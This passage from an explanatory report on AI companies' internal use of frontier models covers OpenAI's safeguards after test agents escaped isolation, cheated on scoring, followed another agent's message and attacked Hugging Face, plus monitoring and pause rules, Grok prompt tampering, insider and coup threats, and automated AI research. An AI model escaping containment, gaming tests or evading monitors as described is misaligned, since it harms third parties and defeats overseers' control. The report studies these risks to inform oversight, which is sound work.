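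Besides having weaker restraints, some of the agents had far more time to look for a way around those that remained. To find the upper limit of their ability, OpenAI let them reason for much longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to end up on the message board. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there.

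### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the research model, encrypted it and withdrew researchers' access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives a second reason for tightening its safeguards. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in the company's safety framework.

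The most important change was to monitoring. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all other tool use too. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause rule addresses what went wrong in June, when staff who had found the source of an alarm decided to let the test continue.

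OpenAI tightened its isolation so that a single failed barrier would no longer let an agent escape. It also changed its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It did not decide to run every customer safeguard in every test, and its technical report still describes running cybersecurity tests without the filters that block dangerous work.

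EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in September, under the new arrangements, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Isolation had failed again, but this time the monitors noticed, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. By November it had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that also stopped the output if the system itself stopped working.

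### How well the case for weaker safeguards holds up

Kwon and Casper explain that a company controls its own environment and knows who its employees are, so it can accept some risk from weaker safeguards in return for better performance. This common defence is a fair reason to relax a filter meant to stop anonymous strangers. It is less convincing where an employee might misuse the model in secret, and it doesn't apply to an agent that acts without instructions. OpenAI, for example, knew everyone who was running ExploitGym, and none of them asked for the attack on Hugging Face.

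A better argument for switching off safeguards is the need to measure a model's true ability. A test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, and the company might release a model without knowing what an attacker could get out of it. This justifies switching off safeguards that block or refuse the test tasks, but not monitors, because a monitor that only observes doesn't affect the score unless someone stops the run.

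Monitoring can make the measurement more accurate. Most of the agents in the incident had already got the right answer to their task by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software did not check how they had found it. Without monitoring, the test could have credited the models with exploits they never carried out. The agents had read a public description of a stricter scoring method, and many kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought their stolen answers would not be enough.

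Some safeguards made for the public are also poorly suited to the risks inside a company. A filter for requests about weapons won't catch an agent secretly altering a training script. OpenAI had a similar problem with its long-running model. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The company built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. A poor fit is therefore a reason to replace a safeguard and doesn't excuse leaving the gap open.

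Safety monitoring during development takes 20% extra computing, according to eWeek, and OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter internal controls have slowed research. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running work deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. These burdens may justify lighter monitoring of a weak model with no tools, but they are a weaker reason for it when a model can break into other companies' computers.

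An objection from the other side is that even good monitoring is only a stopgap. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause the long-running model and explain why. But he did not accept catching constant escape attempts as a lasting plan when the models keep getting better at escaping. The September case gives some support to both views, since the monitors worked but a model had again tried to get out. For now, a company has little choice but to monitor the models it has while it tries to train better ones. It should not treat a good record of catching escape attempts as proof that its models are safe.

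### Protections do not follow the model inside

Many safeguards, such as filters, automatic review and the customers' system prompt, are part of the software around the model's weights, so they don't apply when an employee runs the weights in another environment. This creates a governance problem because a company can accurately describe how well it protects its customers while its own staff run the same model with much less protection. Anyone judging the company's internal use needs to ask which safeguards are on in each environment, which are off and why, and what has replaced them.

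OpenAI has moved towards this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the emphasis is on containing the model. During internal deployment, it shifts to testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour closely, because employees may by then be using a model that has access to the internet and the company's systems. Protection against misuse by the public becomes a priority only with external deployment. The move from research to internal deployment therefore needs particular care, because the company removes some of the barriers around the model and relies instead on its monitors and the staff who respond to their alerts.

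## Deciding who may use the model and change how it behaves

Safeguards limit what a system will do for its users, but the company also has to decide who may use it, which is a question of privileged access. An employee may be allowed to use a system but not to change how it behaves.

When companies release a product, they often start with a small group of users and adjust the safeguards before giving more people access. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could not tell whether companies did the same with their own staff. At least two companies have since done something similar, OpenAI with its long-running model and Anthropic with Mythos Preview.

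### Who the users are

Stix and colleagues describe three groups of people who might have access, and add that AI systems may themselves be users.

| Users | Main benefit | Main risk | Who could notice abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | Staff in many different jobs find uses and faults | Anyone with an account, perhaps including contractors, could misuse or leak the system | Many colleagues, though few see anyone else's sessions |
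| Selected teams | The company can choose fewer people, for their expertise, seniority or security clearance | Other staff may not know what the system can do or what the team does with it | Teammates, and security staff if they read the logs |
| A few leaders | A leak is least likely | Leaders could use the system for their own ends | Perhaps only the engineers who run it, and the board if it knows |
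| Other AI systems | Work continues without waiting for people | Mistakes and unauthorised goals can spread between systems | Automated monitors and the staff who answer their alerts |

Giving more people access to a system raises the chance that someone will misuse or leak it, but restricting access leaves fewer people who know enough to object if the company, or someone in it, uses the system badly. A company can ease this trade-off by informing some people who can't use the system. Stix and colleagues want staff with access to be told about the system's dangerous capabilities and the company's plans for it. If the company also told some staff without access, such as its lawyers, they could object to bad uses without being able to misuse the model themselves.

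Giving more employees access to a model also doesn't necessarily mean that more people can see how each employee uses it. Thousands may use the same assistant, but each session is private unless someone reads the logs. Wide access is more likely to lead staff to question the company's general use of a system than to help them catch a colleague misusing it.

Within the leadership group, Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the executives and the board, for the executives alone, and for the chief executive alone. Including the board matters a lot because it can usually dismiss a chief executive, but it has no reason to act on a system it doesn't know about.

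Other AI systems may become a system's only users, and then no employee would see its output in ordinary work. Kwon and Casper describe setups where one system decides which others to call on, and they warn that systems working together can behave in ways that none of them would alone. The agent that acted on another agent's message during the attack on Hugging Face is a small example.

### The power to change a system

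Someone who can reconfigure a shared system affects everyone who uses it, while an ordinary user mostly affects their own session. There are several ways to reconfigure a system, and some leave much clearer traces than others.

The simplest way to change how the model behaves is to edit its system prompt. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could write anything there could tell the system to always act in that employee's interest. Kwon and Casper note that a badly written prompt can also steer a system towards harm by accident. Because a prompt is short and readable, a reviewer can compare the old text with the new and restore the old version within minutes.

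Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on extra examples, changes the model's weights. Nobody can tell what has changed in the model by inspecting the weights directly, so a reviewer has to examine the training examples and test the model. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so Stix and colleagues want security strong enough that no employee can carry out a large fine-tuning run unmonitored.

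Stix and colleagues report that some companies also appear to let staff fine-tune copies of base models, and that the resulting variants can be hard to track. A variant may contain harmful code that its maker did not intend and that a review of the original model would miss. Other staff may then reuse the variant without checking it.

Finally, an employee can connect a system to new tools or data. This gives the system access to more of the company without changing the model or its prompt, and it brings the dangers already described for read, write and execute permissions.

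### How staff changed Grok's prompt

The best-documented cases of employees changing a system without approval come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He also said Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

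Less than three months later, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. xAI issued an explanation on 15 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement, in which xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

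If the February account is accurate, one employee could change a live product alone. By May xAI had a review process, but someone could get round it. A rule that a colleague must approve each change is weak if the software accepts unapproved changes. Both accounts come from xAI, which did not name anyone or explain how the person avoided review in May, so outsiders can't check whether a manager knew.

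The May change might also have had effects its author did not intend. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this could have been a side effect of an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The evidence for that instruction is a prompt Grok produced when users asked, so it is far from certain that the instruction existed.

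Grok was a public product, so outsiders noticed both changes, in February by reading the prompt and in May by seeing the strange answers. Babuschkin said of the first case that "the system is working as it should", which was true in that the public had caught the mistake. The public can't see an internal research assistant's prompt or answers. A hidden instruction might only make the assistant favour one team's proposals or play down a safety concern, and its few users might never see an answer odd enough to report.

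Publishing the prompt would not reveal every change either. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected fine-tuning or some other control. A routine model update could also explain the difference, and reading the prompt would not show which explanation was right. In a July letter, US lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

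### Insiders who misuse the model

Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology and work for a foreign government among the reasons an employee or contractor might turn against the company. Such a person could use an internal model to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. They could also sabotage the next model, for example by corrupting its training data or the AI systems that grade it, and the damage might stay hidden while the company built later models on the sabotaged one.

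The extra danger depends on how much more help the internal model gives than the public ones. If it is only slightly better at helping with weapons, a malicious employee gains little from working at the company. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that compare the two, repeated after each significant advance. They also want companies to test whether a model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. A helpful-only model would not refuse them, so they ask companies to count the people who can use one.

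Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which states that "sophisticated insiders" are outside the scope of the security standard the company was then applying. Anthropic wrote that defending against them would require more investment in security than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues use "sophisticated" to mean people such as those working with a foreign intelligence service, so the exclusion doesn't mean that Anthropic has no defence against an angry employee acting alone.

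### Outsiders who steal the model or work through an insider

A thief who copies the weights can run the model anywhere, indefinitely. Breaking into an account is also serious, but the company can recover from it, because the intruder can use the model only until the company notices and cuts them off.

Delaney and colleagues doubt that internal models are easier to steal than public ones, and think they may be harder. They worry more about outsiders who cooperate with someone inside. Acharya and Delaney think the industry's security is probably insufficient against states and other capable attackers. These positions are compatible, because an internal model can be a more valuable target even if it is no easier to steal than a public one.

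Outsiders can use a restricted model through an insider's access without obtaining its weights, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. More than two weeks later they were reportedly still using it, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

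By then Anthropic had given the model to about 40 outside companies, so the deployment was no longer purely internal. The weakness is still relevant because contractors also work on internal models. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor to Anthropic, so giving fewer companies access might not have kept them out.

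The episode shows that a company's access list is incomplete if it leaves out people who can reach the model through a supplier. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have broken in is a guess, because an amateur's success in finding a web address doesn't show that a state has done the same.

Outsiders may also gain access by tricking employees with a convincing message or by threatening them. Delaney and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise these approaches and giving them a confidential way to report being targeted. They also recommend security tests that simulate an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service, since an employee with that backing can do much more than one acting alone.

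### Leaders who use exclusive access to gain power

Defences against a rogue employee depend on someone more senior enforcing the rules, which won't happen if the person misusing the system runs the company.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups*. So far, a leader trying to seize a government has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do these people's work, a very small group could seize power without their help. A head of state might replace personnel with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone at a developer might train a secret loyalty into a model that armed forces later adopt. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to a system with superhuman ability in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or cyberattack, and use it to gain power.

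Exclusive access is the route to seizing power most closely tied to internal deployment, though building a secret loyalty into a model would also require the power to reconfigure it. Stix and colleagues draw on this argument to describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. They may begin with harmless projects and gradually move to personal ones. Corporate wrongdoing usually needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but in this scenario the system would do the work, leaving fewer people who could refuse or testify. If the armed forces had come to rely on AI by then, the group might be able to take over automated weapons or prevent an effective response.

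In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. The estimate covers all routes to such a coup and is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

Exclusive access to a model confers great power only if nobody else has a comparable one. By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models stronger than their public ones, so neither was alone at the frontier. Rivals and governments with similar systems can use them to detect and resist an attempted takeover. The usual reply is that a company could quickly turn a small lead into a large one by using AI to speed up its own research, but nobody has yet seen a lead grow that far.

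A second doubt is that a model that excels at hacking and persuasion doesn't command an army. The most alarming scenarios require governments to automate their forces without keeping independent control of them. Governments would make that decision, not the AI company, and they could decide against it. A leader would also need engineers and data centres to run the model in secret, at least until AI could do the engineers' jobs as well.

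These doubts are strong reasons to think a coup is unlikely in the near future, but they apply less to smaller abuses, which need neither an army nor a large lead. A chief executive could use an unrestricted model to search employees' messages for critics, or to prepare a misleading case for the board. Much the same precautions guard against both, so a company that thinks a coup far-fetched still has reason to apply its access rules to its leaders, as Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Stix and colleagues also propose testing whether a model would help with a coup, but in 2025 this was only an idea.

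### The available controls and what they cost

**Tiered access** gives people only the access their work requires. Stix and colleagues suggest full access for selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, and little or none for teams such as sales, with permissions narrowing as models become more capable. Delaney and colleagues would define the tiers by type of access, separating people who can only put questions to a model from those who can fine-tune it or reach its weights. Their tiers also cover the weights of retired models, which can still be dangerous. Restricting access makes the people excluded less productive and tempts them to borrow a colleague's account. If permissions expire automatically, people don't keep access they no longer need, but someone has to renew the permissions they still need.

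**Clearance** means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access. It slows hiring and intrudes on privacy, and foreign researchers may be unable to get a government clearance. It also does little to predict grievances that develop later. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

**Logging** records who used a system, what they asked and what they changed. Stix and colleagues suggest daily reviews of usage, alerts for unusual patterns and automatic lockouts for violations. Reading the logs takes more work than storing them, and staff may avoid asking a model frank questions if they think a manager will see. The logs are also a target for thieves because they contain the company's research. They are little use against senior people who can delete them, so the company should store them where the people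 being logged can't alter them.

**Approval by a second person** suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as copying weights or changing a prompt that the whole company uses. Stix and colleagues compare it to the dual control of nuclear weapons. Requiring a second approval causes delay, and an approver who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. A junior employee may find it hard to refuse a chief executive. In an emergency, the company can let one person restore the last approved prompt while still requiring two to introduce a new one.

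**Separate rights to use and to reconfigure** don't inconvenience most employees, because they only need to use the system. They mainly burden researchers, who change prompts and fine-tune models all the time. A company could let researchers modify isolated copies freely and require approval before a copy reaches other staff or gets new tools. It would also need a register that names an owner for each variant, and someone to keep that register up to date.

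**Rules for AI systems** treat each system as a user with its own identity and permissions, an approach that Stix and colleagues take from Google DeepMind. If an agent works under an employee's account instead, investigators may be unable to tell which of them took an action, and a guilty employee can blame the agent. The company should also stop agents from passing on access given to them for one task, and from serving as the second approver of a change.

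Keeping an AI system's permissions narrow makes it less useful if the company wants it to work like an engineer. The essay *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* reports that security staff at AI companies often fail to anticipate what AI systems will be like as insiders, and tend to picture them working only with small, locked-down pieces of infrastructure. One reader objected in the essay's discussion that people become the bottleneck wherever an AI system has fewer privileges than an employee, so competition will push companies to widen their systems' access. Security staff who plan only for locked-down systems may therefore be unprepared for the access their company actually grants.

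### Accountability among insiders

When a customer misuses a model, the company has little reason to hesitate before closing the account. When someone inside the company misuses it, the person who finds out may work with them or depend on the same project. If that someone is an executive, the person reading the logs may be reporting on someone who can fire them. The company therefore has to put on itself some of the pressure that public scrutiny puts on its products.

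The staff who review logs should not report to the people whose use they review, and they need to be able to take concerns about executives directly to the board. The board needs to know which systems exist and who can use or change them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. If only five executives had access, outsiders would learn from this disclosure that very few people are in a position to object. They would still need whistleblower protections and outside checks to find out what those executives are doing.

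A practical test is whether the developer can name, for each person who can use or reconfigure a system, including the chief executive, someone else who would notice if that person abused it and could stop them. In February 2025, apparently nobody else at xAI would have seen the change to Grok's prompt before it took effect. Grok's users noticed it afterwards, but a model used only inside the company has no public users to do the same.

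## Deciding what work the model may do

Once a company has decided who may use an internal model, it has to decide how much of a job the model may do without a person, and which jobs are too important to hand over on the same terms as the rest.

### Three levels of delegation

Stix and colleagues describe three levels of increasing autonomy. In light professional use, the model helps an employee with a task the employee is doing. In work support, the employee hands over part of the work and uses the result. A virtual worker takes on a whole project and makes its own decisions. In the extreme case, virtual workers replace entire teams.

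A company could use a model at any of these levels to clean the text for its next training run. In light use, an engineer asks the model why a filter is removing too many documents, then fixes the filter. In work support, the model writes a new filter and the engineer tests it before switching it on. As a virtual worker, the model compares dozens of filters over a weekend, picks one and applies it to the whole collection.

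A use can move up a level without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer who approves every filter without reading it has in effect given the model the whole job. Stix and colleagues also count cases where one system's output decides what another system does next as work support. In those cases, there may be no engineer between the two systems. A company should therefore classify a use by what people actually check.

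The level of delegation alone is a poor guide to danger. An agent that books meeting rooms unaided is a virtual worker but can do little harm. A researcher who asks a model one question about an ambiguous safety test, and believes a wrong answer, may clear a dangerous model for use.

### Which work has high stakes

Charnock and colleagues list the kinds of work that shape a developer's research and infrastructure, and Kwon and Casper add analysis of users and company strategy. The examples and faults in the table are illustrations.

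| Work | Example | What an unnoticed fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | An agent rewrites the software that runs a training job | Change what later models learn |
| Generating training data | A model writes practice problems and grades the answers | Pass its own errors or habits to the next model |
| Evaluating models | A model scores another model's safety tests | Let a dangerous model pass |
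| Safety research | An agent designs a monitor for other agents | Leave a gap that later agents can use |
| Running infrastructure | An agent assigns computing power and repairs servers | Give other agents resources nobody approved |
| Analysing user data | A system predicts what keeps each user engaged | Expose or manipulate a very large number of people |
| Advising on strategy | A system recommends which projects to fund | Steer the company on bad or biased advice |

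Evaluation and safety research need particular care because the company relies on them to catch faults in everything else. If one model writes the training code and also scores the tests on the resulting model, the same flaw could affect both. Using different models for the two jobs helps, though less if they come from the same family.

The last two kinds of work in the table raise a different concern. Kwon and Casper describe a company that gives a capable system full access to its users' behaviour, including their emotional responses and social connections, to make its products more engaging. This could harm users immediately, without any new model, whereas most of the other work affects the public later, through the models it helps build.

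### How automated AI research speeds itself up

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train, test or improve other AI systems. Early programs did narrow tasks, such as trying out many model designs (neural architecture search) or tuning training settings. In 2024 the company Sakana AI presented its "AI Scientist", an early attempt to automate a machine-learning study from start to finish. A current frontier model can help at many points in AI research, which makes a feedback loop possible.

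The loop starts when a company uses its best model alongside its researchers. The model writes code and runs experiments, so the company finds improvements sooner, such as a training method that needs less computing power for the same result. The company uses those improvements to train a better model. The new model then takes over the research work and, because it is better at research, may lead to the next improvement even sooner. With each round, the company has reason to shift more of the work from people to models.

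In an example from Stix and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, so after *t* years algorithms are 3^*t* times as efficient. If AI researchers raise the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, efficiency after *t* years is 9^*t*. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company then makes in six months the progress that used to take a year. This doubles the rate of progress, though Stix and colleagues say it triples. Tripling the rate would bring a 27-fold gain in a year, and the company would make the same progress in four months.

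The example also leaves out the feedback loop, because the yearly gain stays at ninefold. Progress would keep accelerating only if each new model improved research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise, the company would move faster for a while and then slow down.

### Two risks of the loop

Even a steady doubling of the pace of research would make oversight harder. Stix and colleagues expect a developer to replace its research system as soon as it has a better one, which leaves less time to test each system before it starts work on the next. Staff might monitor one system well and still be unable to keep up with its successors. Stix and colleagues also quote Google DeepMind's expectation that the automation of AI research will bring "a period of elevated risk", because people will have to make decisions in less time than they are used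 to.

People outside the company would have even less warning. Anyone can measure progress in public models by using them, but a company could go through several generations internally before releasing one. Governments and the makers of vulnerable software might then face several years' worth of new abilities at once.

The other risk is that a misaligned system could influence its successors. A system that writes training code, generates data and designs tests could make the next model share its goals, or could hold back research that would expose those goals. It could also unintentionally pass on a flaw in its behaviour through the data it produces. Good results would make the problem harder to see, because the company would trust the system with more work.

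Stix and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and it assumes that researchers have not solved misalignment. But the developers take the combination seriously. Kaplan wrote that, because of the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means the loop once AI systems largely run it.

### What companies have measured

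The simplest evidence of how much AI developers use AI in their own work is the share of their code that it writes. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a figure of about 90% of the company's internal code by the start of 2026. These shares don't measure how much time people saved, since an engineer may still decide what to build, explain it to the model and fix the result.

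Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research that represents. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before and that the code was no wordier. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents had then more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

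The main question is whether coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code still needs as much planning and discussion as before. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise is more than this allows. Either researchers have found ways to code more and plan less, for example by trying an idea instead of debating it, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. A reader of Kwa's analysis favoured something like the second explanation, suggesting that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

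*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest time horizons from METR's tests of models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

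METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers it can check, so they represent much of the work of building AI but not all of it. A model also fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so the horizon does not show how long a project a company can safely leave to it. These time horizons are also for public models, not the stronger ones inside the companies.

### What staff report

Self-reports tend to give larger numbers. In Anthropic's survey on Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold rise in productivity on average. That figure is a mean, so a few very high answers could have raised it, and it reflects whatever each person took productivity to mean.

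METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. It found the results to be weak evidence about the level of risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work, which is also a problem for a survey about a newer model.

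The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In METR's (2026) own survey, published in May, participants gave a median estimate of three times for their gain in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for the gain in the value of their work. Value can rise less than speed if AI mainly leads people to do more tasks of little importance. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of the earlier research on overestimates.

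The usual experiment for measuring how much AI helps developers no longer works. METR had been paying open-source developers $50 an hour to do tasks of their choice, some with AI and some without. METR (2026) reports that by February 2026 more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them unaided. The experiment therefore misses the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, so it likely underestimates the benefit. Self-reports probably overestimate it, so the true figure may lie somewhere in the wide range between the two.

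*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. It came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By the autumn, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelve times from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The estimates are months apart and cover different models and kinds of work, so they don't show a sevenfold rise in half a year.

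### Whether the models are improving faster

A company can write much more code without making better models any sooner. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on staffing, computing power, AI use and the test scores of released and unreleased models.

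METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to tests than other companies'.

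AI's contribution to this is harder to estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot follow the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

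The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the doubling of Anthropic's pace in late 2025 may have come from training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, likewise found that reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration across the industry in three of four measures.

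This is a serious alternative. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted doesn't show that AI researchers are responsible. METR may have had good grounds for its 80%, but outsiders can't see them. The evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is therefore stronger than the public evidence about the cause.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has started to fall about seven times faster, which raises a similar problem. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated this from OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes are enough to explain the change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described Spud,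 a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. If gw is right, the fast decline should fade once OpenAI has caught up, but a decline that continued through 2027 would be harder to explain without AI's help.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic has tied a rule to the pace of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met this condition. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed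 with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Reasonable estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling is likely to act late.

### Whether computing power and judgement will hold progress back

Many people doubt that AI can greatly speed up AI research. New ideas need experiments, and experiments need computer chips, which a company can't copy the way it copies AI agents. A large training run takes weeks, even if its code was written quickly. Somebody also has to judge which experiments are worth running, and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made.

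Cotra estimates how strong these limits are. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on research that makes that computing power more effective. She reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress through research alone would require research to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of research is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Because each discovery is also harder than the last, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would by now need to work about ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double its old pace.

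A tenfold gain in labour would thus have produced only a twofold gain in progress. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold figure that staff report, but the match is weak confirmation because her estimate is very uncertain and self-reports are unreliable.

Those who expect further acceleration reply that a limit can slow the loop without stopping it. Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so research also loosens the limit on computing power. Humans may also lose their advantage in judgement, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks,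 so outsiders can't tell how carefully METR was able to rule them out.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The limits are a good reason not to treat that as a forecast. But experts have also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. For a company deciding what work to delegate, the dispute over an intelligence explosion is less urgent than it sounds, because its reviewers can fall behind long before one happens.

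### When people can no longer check everything

At a hypothetical company, 400 agents each propose 25 code changes a day, 10,000 in all. The company has 200 reviewers who can each properly check 20 changes a day, so people review 4,000, or 40%. If a better model quadruples the agents' output to 40,000 changes a day, the same reviewers can check only 10%. The company would need 800 reviewers to get back to 40%, and 2,000 to check everything.

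Oversight has fallen even though nobody decided to reduce it and reviewers are working as hard as before. If the company spreads reviews evenly across all changes, a change to the code that trains its next model is as likely to go unread as a change to the colour of a button. Asking reviewers to work four times as fast would lead them to approve changes without really reading them.

A better approach is to choose the changes that must have human review. The company might ask whether a mistake could carry over into a later model, whether anyone could undo it, and whether another check would catch it. On that basis it might require review of all changes to the following:

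- code and data for large training runs
- the software that monitors agents or sets their permissions
- the tests that decide whether a new model may go into use.

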